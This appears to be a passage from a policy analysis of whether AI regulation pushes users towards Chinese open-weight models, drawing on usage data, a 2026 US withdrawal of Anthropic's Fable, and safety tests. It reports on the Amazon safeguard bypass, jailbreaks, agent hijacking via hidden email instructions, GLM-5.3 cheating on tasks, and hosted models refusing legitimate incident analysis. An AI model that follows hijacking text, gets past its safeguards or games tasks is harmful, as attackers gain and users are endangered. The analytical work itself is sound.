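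The RAND data end before the strongest Chinese models appeared. The economics blog Conversable Economist (2026) points out that they also leave out open-weight models that organisations download and run themselves, because this use doesn't show up in website traffic.

Download counts capture some of that use but also exaggerate it. Alibaba's Qwen models had passed 700 million downloads in January and have now passed one billion, according to an opinion piece in Fortune (2026). But a single download may serve a whole company or sit unused on a student's laptop. App downloads are closer to a count of people. An Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (2026), cites an estimate by the market research firm Sensor Tower that 930,000 people downloaded Moonshot's Kimi app in the week after the K3 release, about 86,000 of them in the United States. R1's history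 is a reason not to assume that they are still using it.

### Businesses mostly add Chinese models to American ones

Ramp's payment records show a slow rise in the use of open-weight models by American companies. Ramp can't see which model a company uses, so it counts payments to platforms that offer many models, such as OpenRouter. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* reports that 4.5 per cent of businesses that pay for AI used such a platform in January 2026 and 5.8 per cent in June. By August the figure was 6.4 per cent, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. Some of these companies will have used the platforms only for closed models, but the method also misses companies that run open weights on their own machines or use them through an ordinary cloud provider.

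Of the businesses on these platforms in June, 96.4 per cent also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. Their median spending on AI that month was $248 per employee, compared with about $11 for the typical business that pays for AI. Ramp concludes that open and Chinese models do not appear to be replacing the American ones.

That conclusion goes a little further than the evidence, because a company that moved nine-tenths of its work from Claude to Kimi would still count as an Anthropic customer. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* attributes 80 per cent of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic to 1 per cent of firms, so a few large customers could shift a lot of use while barely changing the number of customers. Still, there was no sign of a general exodus by the autumn. Ramp's chief economist, Kharazian (2026), reported in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that AI spending reached a new peak in October.

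Companies were moving away from the most expensive models, but largely towards cheaper ones from the same developers. The *Financial Times* report *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Hammond, 2026) used Ramp's spending data from 70,000 companies. More than two months after its release, Fable 5 accounted for only about 11 per cent of customers' spending on Anthropic's tools. Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5 overtook it within weeks. Ramp cautions in *Cracks in the AI Thesis* that its Fable figures come from customers of its token-tracking product, who are somewhat more technical than its usual sample.

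Customers who switch from Fable to Opus stay with the same developer, so this switch isn't the kind that opponents of rules on leading AI developers warn about.

Menlo's figures suggest that Chinese models receive, roughly estimated, a little under 4 per cent of what US businesses pay for tokens. Menlo commissioned a survey of 400 American decision-makers in September 2026, and its report contains the widely repeated finding that Chinese models take 89 per cent of what US businesses spend on open models. Kimi alone had 61 per cent and Llama 7. But open models are a small part of total spending. Their share rose from 11 to 19 per cent over the year, and Menlo's growth rates for open and closed models show that this must be a share of tokens. At Menlo's average prices of $0.13 per million tokens for open models and $0.70 for closed ones, 19 per cent of tokens is about 4 per cent of the money.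 Over the same year, the share of business AI spending that went to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google rose from 50 to 69 per cent.

The available measures give very different impressions partly because each leaves out a different group of users:

| Measure | Finding | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens on OpenRouter | Closed models of four US laboratories fell to 23% by July 2026 | Chatbot subscribers, companies that buy directly from developers, and models people run themselves |
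| Requests on OpenRouter | Chinese models 48%, three US companies 40% in October 2026 | The same users, and the size of each job |
| Website visits | US services 93% in August 2025 | Apps, use through other software, and models people run themselves |
| Downloads of weights | Qwen past one billion | Whether anyone uses the copy |
| Businesses paying a multi-model platform | 6.4% of those that pay for AI in August 2026 | Companies that host models elsewhere, and how much work each has moved |
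| Business spending on tokens | Open models about 4%, from Menlo's figures | Free use, and most private individuals |

None of these measures would identify the few misusers whose switching matters most. Someone running an uncensored model at home would show up only as a download, which nobody could distinguish from other users' downloads.

### Why users say they moved

Price is the reason users give most often. Curt Meinhold, a technology executive in North Carolina, told the Associated Press that he preferred to pay "a handful of cents" per million output tokens instead of $30 to $50, because over 90 per cent of people don't need Anthropic's best models. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase also said it was switching to cut costs. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, defended using Qwen for customer service as "fast and cheap", according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Dong-A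 Ilbo reported in October that DeepSeek charged as little as 15 cents per million input tokens, while OpenAI charged $2 for GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic $4 for Opus 5.5.

Cheaper tokens don't always reduce spending. Median spending by Ramp's platform users rose 21 per cent between May and June, and Ramp suggests that cheaper models let these firms do more with AI. This fits the example of the company that would never have bought the extra 70 units at Anthropic's prices.

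Low prices attract users only if the model is good enough, and by 2026 Chinese models were good enough for a lot of routine work. Li Jianian, an entrepreneur in Los Angeles who runs Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on a local server, told The Business Times that he finds it as good as Claude for around 70 per cent of his daily tasks. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that companies were already leaving premium models for cheaper Chinese ones before Kimi K3 came out. K3 then attracted people who wanted more than a low price. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, switched to it within days for much of his everyday work, and told the Associated Press that it "just seems snappier" than Fable.

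People's explanations for choosing a model aren't always reliable. Krikorian cited speed as a reason for using K3, yet according to Taboga's figures, K3 produced 33 tokens per second at release and Fable produced 73. Krikorian may have used a faster host or noticed something other than raw speed, but a survey that recorded his reason as "speed" could mislead us about what drew him to K3.

Some companies want weights they can control and modify. According to Fortune (2026), such weights offer more room for fine-tuning and more assurance that a developer won't use a customer's data to train a competing product. Harvey, a San Francisco company that sells AI to lawyers, built its first in-house model by training Kimi K3 further. Harvey claims the model has leading performance on complex legal tasks at lower cost, Global Times reports. But this reason applies to relatively few companies. In Menlo's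 report, only 10 per cent of AI developers trained an existing model further in 2026, up from 6 per cent a year earlier. And Kharazian told The Decoder that the American companies paying DeepSeek directly were sending their data through its platform, so control over data can't have been their motive.

A few developers can still move many users to other models. When Harvey changes the model its product runs on, the lawyers who use it may come to depend on a Chinese model without choosing it or even noticing.

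Companies that need a large open model also have few American options. According to a Hugging Face report published on 14 August 2026 and cited by Global Times, the largest open model from a Chinese laboratory was bigger than any American release in almost every month of the year. The largest American open model had fewer than 130 billion parameters in five of seven months, while the Chinese maximum ranged from 754 billion to 2.78 trillion. Some of the large American models were built on Chinese ones. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China told The Business Times that the United States lacked a good competitor in the market for cheap models that users can control.

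### Regulation as a possible cause

None of these users mentioned safety tests, published plans or incident reports. Their silence is weak evidence that such duties had no effect, because customers may not know that a law caused a refusal or delay. When people did mention government action, they usually meant restrictions on access. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-comparison platform Arena, told the Associated Press that restricting an American model can immediately create an opening for a Chinese one. The analysts and investors Hammond spoke to said that by August, political uncertainty mattered less to customers than price and performance.

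Hammond's report also gives one example of a rule that seems to have made a leading model less attractive. Kharazian said that data-retention rules imposed by the Trump administration had hampered Fable's adoption, though Anthropic was already requiring 30-day retention when the June order arrived, so the government may not be responsible for the whole effect. We don't know where the customers who objected went, but the clearest gains in the report went to Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, both closed American models. The Business Times describes a similar case involving a single user. Anthropic, which doesn't offer its services in China, blocked the account of a video creator in Chengdu, and he switched to OpenAI's Codex even though he already used several models.

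Political risk can also push users away from Chinese models. In April, two US House committees wrote to Airbnb about its use of them. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions if an investigation found that Chinese developers had stolen intellectual property. The Business Times also cites a Reuters report that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to the best Chinese models, which gives some support to Mollick's doubt that they would stay open.

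The existing trend makes it very hard to measure the effect of any one law. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and by late July the four laboratories' share of OpenRouter traffic had fallen by 39 percentage points. A simple before-and-after comparison can't separate the law's effect from that of agents, DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, which arrived in the same months. There is also no obvious group of unaffected users to compare with, because SB 53 applies to developers, and their customers in Texas get the same models as those in California.

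Recent price changes are also much larger than anything a modest regulatory duty would add. Ramp's index of the price businesses paid per million tokens fell 41 per cent between March and early autumn, partly because businesses chose cheaper models. OpenAI, facing Chinese competition, planned to cut the price of its smallest GPT-5.6 model by 80 per cent. No one could detect the effect of a 1 per cent price rise from compliance costs amid changes that large.

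The shift so far could make users either more or less likely to switch in response to new rules. Many of the most price-sensitive users have presumably left already, and those who remain may care more about quality or trust. But companies that use both American and Chinese models have already done much of the work of connecting and testing an alternative. If a rule made their American model noticeably worse, they could send more of their work to the Chinese one the same day.

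## What users did when leading models were withdrawn

On Friday 12 June 2026 the US government forced a leading AI model off the market overnight, and by 1 July the model was back. Social scientists call an event like this a natural experiment, because it changes people's circumstances at a known moment and for reasons unrelated to their own behaviour. The effects of a law like SB 53 are hard to separate from those of falling prices and new releases, but with a sudden shutdown we can compare the weeks before and after. The comparison is less reliable in this case because a strong, cheap Chinese open-weight model came out four days after the shutdown and could also have changed which models people used.

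### The order and its reasons

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday of that week. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners working on defensive cybersecurity.

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on the Friday. It required a licence before any foreign person, even an Anthropic employee in the United States, could use either model, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off all its customers. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable a greeting about once a minute, and the script stopped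 getting answers at 9:59 pm.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. A senior official put more weight on Anthropic's conduct, telling FOX Business that the company had responded badly to the problem and lost the administration's trust (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that no such review was required (S&P Global, 2026).

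On 26 June a second letter allowed certain "trusted partners" to use Mythos again. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day. Mondaq, which cites the Congressional Research Service (CRS) brief IF13268 for the two letters, gives the same dates for the order and for Fable's return. MeriTalk's summary of a CRS report published on 31 July also gives 30 June as the date the restrictions ended.

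It isn't clear that the order prevented any harm. Anthropic reviewed the Amazon report and found that many less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also write the same exploit. If that is right, attackers lost nothing when Fable was withdrawn, and the break-even diversion for this order was close to zero, so even a little switching to more dangerous models would have made the order do more harm than good. But Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, and the government has not published its evidence.

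### Anthropic's traffic fell by about 5 per cent

The most detailed figures on what users did come from *Quantitative Analysis*, an independent study from early July. It used daily OpenRouter data on prompt tokens, which cover the text users send to a model but not its replies. Total traffic rose from about 24 trillion tokens in the week before Fable's launch to 29 trillion in launch week and 32 trillion in each of the next two weeks. The shares below come from the study, and the last column is calculated from those shares and totals.

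| Company | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June | Change in weekly tokens, launch week to last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% | −0.3 trillion |
| Z.ai (GLM) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% | +2.1 trillion |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 25.3% | 22.1% | About 0 |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% | +0.6 trillion |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.7% | 7.3% | −0.2 trillion |
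| Xiaomi | 12.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 15.1% | +0.7 trillion |
| MiniMax | 12.0% | 15.6% | 11.6% | 11.3% | −0.9 trillion |
| Tencent | 13.6% | 13.2% | 11.3% | 10.6% | −0.4 trillion |

*Quantitative Analysis* concludes that GLM, the model family of the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), took most of the 3.1 percentage points that Anthropic lost after launch week, but the paper's own figures don't support this well.

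Most of the fall in Anthropic's share came from growth elsewhere. Anthropic's traffic fell about 5 per cent, from 5.95 trillion tokens in launch week to 5.63 trillion in the last week of June. If it had stayed at 5.95 trillion, Anthropic's share would still have fallen to 18.6 per cent, because the total had grown. So about two points of the 3.1-point fall came from the larger market, and only one came from less use of Claude. Launch week is also a high starting point, since a new model attracts people who want to try it. Even with its best model switched off, Anthropic was still handling over a fifth more traffic than in the week before the launch, when it handled about 4.6 trillion tokens.

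The estimate is larger if we assume that Anthropic would otherwise have grown as fast as OpenRouter. If it had kept its launch-week share, it would have had 6.6 trillion tokens in the last week, and its actual total was 15 per cent lower. Using its share from the week before launch week, the shortfall is about 8 per cent. These assumptions are probably too generous to Anthropic, because the leading American companies had been losing share on OpenRouter all year, so the results are a rough ceiling.

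The table also doesn't show who took customers from whom. MiniMax lost 4.3 points of share after launch week, more than Anthropic did, although no government had restricted its models. DeepSeek and Tencent lost about 2.5 points each. GLM could at least as plausibly have taken its traffic from other cheap Chinese models as from Claude. Some of Anthropic's users could have gone to OpenAI, whose traffic grew by 0.6 trillion tokens, about twice Anthropic's loss. Google, MiniMax and Tencent also handled fewer tokens at the end of June than in launch week, although *Quantitative Analysis* calls Anthropic the only major player that missed out on the growth.

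### GLM did not start from zero

The zeros in Z.ai's row are wrong. The study's daily figures show the company's older model, GLM-5.1, was already handling about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, nearly 2 per cent of traffic.

The row seems to count only the new model, GLM-5.2, which handled roughly 300 billion tokens a day in the last week of June. That is 6.6 per cent of the week's total, almost exactly the reported share. With GLM-5.1 added, Z.ai's share was about 7 per cent, so it gained between five and six points over the month. The two models together had close to 8 per cent of traffic the week before, when GLM-5.2 was released (assuming that the Sunday missing from the table resembled the Saturday), so Z.ai's share had already slipped a little by the end of June.

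The eight companies in the table account for almost 100 per cent of traffic in the first two weeks. This is also odd, because *Quantitative Analysis* says it covered 446 models, and these companies didn't make all of them. The totals probably include only the most-used models each week, which would make every share somewhat too high.

Unlike the study, OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026) counts replies as well as prompts and leaves out requests that users keep private. Neither count includes use by customers who paid Anthropic directly for Fable.

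Still, the study's figures look roughly right. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together had 33 per cent in its first week, which matches the June figure in the news agency report that Dawn published. In a 2 June post, the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz (2026) put open-weight models at 69.1 per cent of the tokens that OpenRouter attributed to named models, which leaves about 31 per cent for closed models.

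Most of the decline in the three companies' combined share came before the order. Dawn reported that their share dropped from 55 to 33 per cent between January and June, but it was already 33 per cent in the week of 2–8 June, before Fable launched. It was 29 per cent by the end of the month, so at most about four points of the decline came after the order. Readers of Dawn's report could easily conclude that the order caused much of the drop, because the report also described the order and quoted users who were now looking at open models.

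### Four days with Fable gone and GLM-5.2 not yet out

The June data can't show whether the ban pushed users to open-weight and foreign models, mainly because GLM-5.2 came out four days after the ban and would have gained users in any month. Z.ai announced the model on 16 June and published the weights the next day. (*Quantitative Analysis* incorrectly puts the release one day after the ban.) GLM-5.2 cost a tenth as much as Fable, and its licence lets anyone use and modify it. The popular coding tools Cline and Kilo Code added it on the day of release, and nine companies were already hosting it on OpenRouter when Willison tried it.

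The days between the shutdown and the announcement are more useful, since Fable was gone and GLM-5.2 wasn't yet available. The older GLM-5.1 lost traffic in those days, which suggests that users who lost Fable weren't rushing to GLM. Its traffic fell to 42 billion tokens on Saturday 13 June and 36 billion on Sunday. Those were weekend days, but on Monday it was still only 50 billion, below its usual 63 billion. It jumped to 231 billion on Tuesday, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.2, and to 345 billion on Wednesday. By the following Saturday it had dropped to 31 billion as users settled on the new model.

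So the surge started with Z.ai's launch, not Anthropic's shutdown. The test is limited because it covers only one working day and GLM-5.1 was an ageing model that few Fable users would have wanted. They may have gone to DeepSeek or Xiaomi instead, but the study gives no daily figures for either. Still, the timing counts against the idea that users moved to Chinese models simply because an American one disappeared.

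The order and the launch could also have strengthened each other's effects. News reports often mentioned them together, which was good publicity for Z.ai, and Fable users would have had less reason to try GLM-5.2 if they had kept access to Fable. We can't separate these effects with weekly totals. OpenRouter could separate them much better by following the accounts that used Fable between 9 and 12 June through July and comparing them with similar accounts that never used it.

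### Many users probably went back to older Claude models

Anthropic kept selling its other models and steered customers towards one of them, Opus 4.8. When Willison's script failed, he got an error message with an instruction to use it. Customers could switch by editing the model's name in their code, and they kept the same account, contract and data terms.

In DEV Community's *Anthropic Pulled Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a developer describes moving all the affected work to Opus 4.8 and reports that no project stalled. Not every detail in the post is reliable. It says that Fable was withdrawn six days after the developer began using it for real work, but the model had been public for only three days.

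The traffic data also suggest that some Fable users switched to other Claude models. Use of Anthropic's models on OpenRouter fell by only 0.3 trillion tokens a week, even though use of Fable went to zero. If Fable had been handling more than that in launch week, use of the other Claude models must have risen. But we don't know how much Fable was handling, and some of the later traffic may have come from new customers.

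For safety, this kind of move costs little, because the same company still filters the requests.

Fable was also easy to leave because it had been available only briefly. *Quantitative Analysis* reports that the research firm Forrester expected limited direct losses for Anthropic because companies had not had time to build the model into their systems. Withdrawing a model that thousands of products had relied on for a year would cause much more disruption. It might also drive away more customers, although switching to another model from the same company would again take the least work.

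Some customers tried to get Fable back. Legion LegalTech, a company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that the Commerce Department had exceeded its authority. A firm that had found an equally good replacement would have had less reason to sue.

### The share kept falling after Fable returned

If the shutdown had been the main cause of Anthropic's lower share, some of the loss might have reversed in July. Taboga estimates that the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had 23 per cent of OpenRouter traffic in the week of 20 July, about three weeks after Fable's return. Three of those companies alone had 29 per cent at the end of June, though the two estimates use different methods. The release of Kimi K3 a few days before 20 July may explain part of the difference, and users who left in June may have stayed away. But the simplest explanation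 is that an existing decline continued.

Fable also came back as a slightly worse product. To satisfy the government, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks suspicious ones. It stopped the technique from the Amazon report in over 99 per cent of cases, but Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would also block more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Subscribers could spend only half of their weekly allowance on Fable until 7 July, and after that they had to buy credits to use it.

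These changes are closer to what a frontier duty might do than the shutdown was. With the new classifier, government pressure made a leading model more restrictive, which supports the first link of the substitution argument. Some users on the forum Hacker News called the return a bait and switch. *Quantitative Analysis* reports that by 2 July, complaints about Anthropic's business practices on Hacker News and Reddit had overtaken anger at the government.

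Anthropic reduced users' incentive to leave by sending requests blocked by its classifier to Opus 4.8, an older and somewhat weaker model. A programmer whose harmless request is blocked still gets an answer without opening an account elsewhere. *Quantitative Analysis* describes this as if all coding and debugging went to the older model, but only blocked requests do.

In Ramp's payment records for July, which Willison reproduced, Opus 4.8 had the largest share of spending on Anthropic's models, at 28 per cent. Fable came third, behind the older Sonnet 4.6 at 8.3 per cent. Willison thinks Fable's price made it unpopular. The classifier may also have contributed, but its effect would be hard to isolate in these figures because the usage limits and credits arrived in the same week.

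Government action against a developer can even attract users. On 27 February, during a dispute over military uses of Claude, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The next day, Claude was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store, according to MeriTalk, citing the Congressional Research Service. The public could still use Claude, so people could show support in a way the June shutdown didn't allow. Curiosity probably also played a part.

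### Buyers outside the United States

The order was aimed at foreigners, and they had the strongest reason to look for alternatives. But the June study doesn't separate users by country, and a ministry or bank takes much longer than eighteen days to change suppliers.

At the G7 summit that month, President Macron of France warned that American AI companies would suffer if Washington could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next. In Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), a technology industry source predicted that customers around the world would find it harder to commit to American AI. The Congressional Research Service found that the withdrawal had renewed other countries' efforts to depend less on American technology.

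These are mostly statements of intent, and acting on them may be difficult. Mondaq points out that many national AI projects are built on American or Chinese models. The United Arab Emirates built its K2 Think model on Alibaba's Qwen, and Singapore's main national model moved to a Qwen base. A government that wants to escape American control could therefore end up with a Chinese model under a local name. Both countries may have chosen Qwen for other reasons, such as quality or language coverage, so their choices aren't evidence of the June order's effects.

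The damage to trust came largely from how the government acted. The Commerce Department sent an unpublished letter, gave Anthropic no notice and didn't say how long the restriction would last. Anthropic objected to this process but accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a clear and fair statute. A testing requirement with published criteria would give foreign buyers a much better idea of when a model might be delayed or withdrawn.

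### What this implies for a testing duty

A duty to test before release differs from the June order mainly because it applies before anyone depends on the model, so nobody has to rebuild a product. The developer also knows about the duty in advance and can plan for it. A testing duty should therefore drive away fewer of the affected customers than a sudden shutdown would. If even the shutdown reduced Anthropic's OpenRouter traffic by only 5 to 15 per cent, and some of that traffic went to OpenAI, an ordinary testing duty seems unlikely to cause a mass departure.

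In some respects, though, a general duty would go further than the June order. It would cover all the leading developers at once and apply to every new model. Losing a few weeks each time might gradually drive away the leading developers' customers in a way that one eighteen-day interruption could not.

The traffic data, like the other measures of use, can't show whether the users who left included the few dangerous ones that Fable's safeguards had been hindering.

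OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is probably a better comparison, because the government delayed it instead of withdrawing it. Mayer Brown, which doesn't name the company, writes that on 26 June a developer released its new models first to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and promised wider access within weeks. The general release followed in July. A report that Willison quotes says that OpenAI's annualised revenue then rose 35 per cent in the quarter to date, to over $40 billion, and attributes much of the improvement to the launch. In mid-September, GPT-5.6 Luna, from the same family, was the most-used model on OpenRouter.

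A delay of a few weeks evidently didn't stop customers from adopting GPT-5.6. An earlier launch might have attracted more customers, and OpenAI's low prices surely helped. Its main American rival was also having trouble with the government at the time. Still, good Chinese models were available during the wait and many customers bought GPT-5.6 afterwards, which counts against the view that a short delay sends users permanently to Chinese models.

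### Italy's ChatGPT block in 2023

The best-known earlier withdrawal was in Italy, where the data protection authority ordered OpenAI at the end of March 2023 to stop processing Italian users' data, citing privacy violations and the lack of an age check. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it four weeks later, after adding privacy information, a way for users to opt out of having their data used for training, and an age check.

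In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, a 2023 paper, the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Italian programmers' output fell by around 50 per cent in the first two working days after the block and then recovered. Data on Google searches and on use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location, indicated that Italians had turned to tools for getting around the block.

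So at least some users tried to regain access to ChatGPT. This could work because the block applied only to Italy, so anyone who appeared to be in France could still open ChatGPT. Hiding one's location would not have helped in June 2026, when Anthropic switched its models off everywhere. Italian users in 2023 also had few good alternatives, and free open-weight models were far behind ChatGPT. Someone facing the same block today could download a capable model instead of buying access to a foreign server, but we can't infer from the Italian episode how many people would.

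### Models withheld from the EU

American companies have also withheld some products from the European Union at launch. When Meta released Llama 3.2 in September 2024, its licence barred people and companies based in the EU from using the versions that handle images, but not the text-only ones. Apple brought its AI features to European iPhones in the spring of 2025, about five months after American users got them.

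Meta's decision is more relevant to the supply-side version of the substitution argument. European developers who needed open weights could turn to Alibaba's Qwen2-VL or to Pixtral, an image-reading model from France's Mistral, both released within weeks of Llama 3.2. If most chose Qwen, that would support the argument's prediction that users move to Chinese weights, but if most chose Pixtral, they would have moved to a developer that EU law covers. Download counts by country might help show which model they chose, but public figures of that kind are hard to find.

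We can learn less from Apple's delay. The delayed features were part of the phone's software, and few people would replace a phone because it couldn't summarise their messages. Anyone who wanted an AI assistant could install ChatGPT on the same device.

### Why Hugging Face used GLM-5.2

In July 2026 Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse a break-in to its systems. The company said in its disclosure that it did so because hosted models had refused to do the work. Global Times treats the case as a sign of growing American demand for Chinese models, though it also says the company used the model "as a last resort".

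The June order was not a factor, since the government had lifted it before the break-in, and price doesn't seem to have mattered either. Safety filters work especially poorly for this kind of job because investigating an attack, like planning one, involves handling malicious code and asking how it works.

This switch probably didn't harm the public. Hugging Face was defending itself, and running the weights locally kept the details of the break-in from outside companies. Worryingly, an attacker whose requests are refused can download the same weights just as easily.

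Developers could keep more defenders as users by giving verified security teams a less restricted model. Anthropic already offers Mythos on those terms, and the first customers to regain access in June were American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Such a programme would help during a break-in only if it admitted people quickly. The June order also showed that a restriction based on nationality can shut out defenders in other countries.

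## Whether the alternatives are less safe

A company that replaces Claude with a copy of GLM-5.2 on its own servers stops sending its data to an AI developer, but it also gets a model that will help write attack code for anyone who doesn't announce a malicious purpose. Whether the new model is less safe depends on which danger we mean. We can ask whether it refuses harmful requests, whether hostile text can hijack it, how much damage a malicious user could do with it, how well anyone has tested it, whether anyone can monitor or recall it, and who sees the user's data.

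A model that is easy to hijack mainly endangers the company using it, while one that readily helps criminals endangers the public. The substitution argument is about public safety, so it depends mostly on whether the alternative models have weak refusals and dangerous abilities.

### DeepSeek's results in 2025

The usual evidence that Chinese models are less safe comes from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models. In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks.

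CAISI sent the models openly malicious requests together with a common jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's refusals. R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, complied with 94 per cent of the requests, while the American models complied with 8 per cent. *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, from the think tank CSIS, describes an early test by the network company Cisco in which DeepSeek's model blocked none of the harmful prompts.

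CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email, and the agent follows them instead of the user's instructions. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow the malicious instructions as agents running on the leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over login details.

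CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models, but that ratio sounds more dramatic than the underlying rates. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that V3.1 repeated such narratives in 5 per cent of its English answers and 12 per cent of its Chinese ones, against 2 to 3 per cent for the American models. The news site iHLS wrote that DeepSeek's answers to 190 political and historical questions "consistently" reflected the party's views, which is too strong if Ticong's rates are right.

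### Refusals have improved, except for hacking

In July 2026, CAISI tested GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese model from Z.ai, with 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a plainly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks (*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, 2026). The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

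GLM-5.2 behaved very differently when nobody mentioned a crime. CAISI gave it ten tasks from ExploitBench, a test built by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, and it never refused. In each task, the model receives a flawed version of V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, along with the patch that fixes the flaw. It then has to write the most powerful exploit it can, meaning code that takes advantage of the flaw. Refusing all such work would hamper defenders, as Hugging Face found, but an attacker can leave out the reason for asking.

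In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct, so the result doesn't show how useful they would be to someone making a weapon.

Other models helped with hacking just as readily. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on networks. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused, but testers got past this by repeating the request a few times.

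Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, is a good test of whether extra care before release helps. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that Z.ai would hold back the weights for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its controls. The controls were still weak. The security company Irregular ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated attack scenarios, and it never refused, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, reports that simple techniques got around the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. None of these techniques worked on Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic sells a competing product, but Irregular's result also suggests that GLM-5.3's controls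 are weak.

The two weeks may also have given organisations time to fix their systems. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Z.ai warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems before it published the weights. Fixing a vulnerability protects people whether or not the model refuses to exploit it.

Closed models can be tricked too, but Anthropic could block the Amazon researchers' technique for every Fable user, while Z.ai has no such control over copies of GLM-5.3. Further training can also remove the safeguards from any open-weight model, so tests that use only prompts give a lower bound on what a misuser could get from it.

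### GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking

CAISI's twelvefold figure covers one developer's models in 2025, and GLM-5.2 did much better nine months later. CAISI tested it in a simulated office, hiding attacks in emails, calendar entries and documents. CAISI first used the best of 31 public attacks for each situation, and none succeeded. It then used an automated system that kept generating new attacks. GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than the other open-weight models tested, but not for as long as the closed American models.

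Easy hijacking is not a feature of Chinese models in general, since GLM-5.2's hijacking results were fairly close to the American ones. An article in Just Security proposed standards for trustworthy AI that would cover jailbreaks, hijacking, hidden backdoors and political slant, and claimed that on the evidence to date "no Chinese model would come close" to passing. GLM-5.2 might well fail such a standard because of its biology answers or its help with exploits.

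### A lag measured in months

A model that helps every criminal who asks is less of a threat if it isn't very capable. Researchers usually express the capability gap as a lag, meaning the time since the leading closed models performed at the same level.

CAISI uses a method from school testing. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of many models on many tasks. On CAISI's published scale, every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. In spring 2026 DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

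CAISI (2026) concluded that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was released eight months earlier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to publish, the lag appeared to be two months. Developers can select flattering benchmarks, and a model's training data may also have included public test questions. CAISI had fixed its list of tests in advance, and V4 Pro did especially badly on two whose questions weren't public. On one of these, which involves translating software between programming languages, it scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. This evaluation covered only capability and cost, so it provides no new evidence on refusals.

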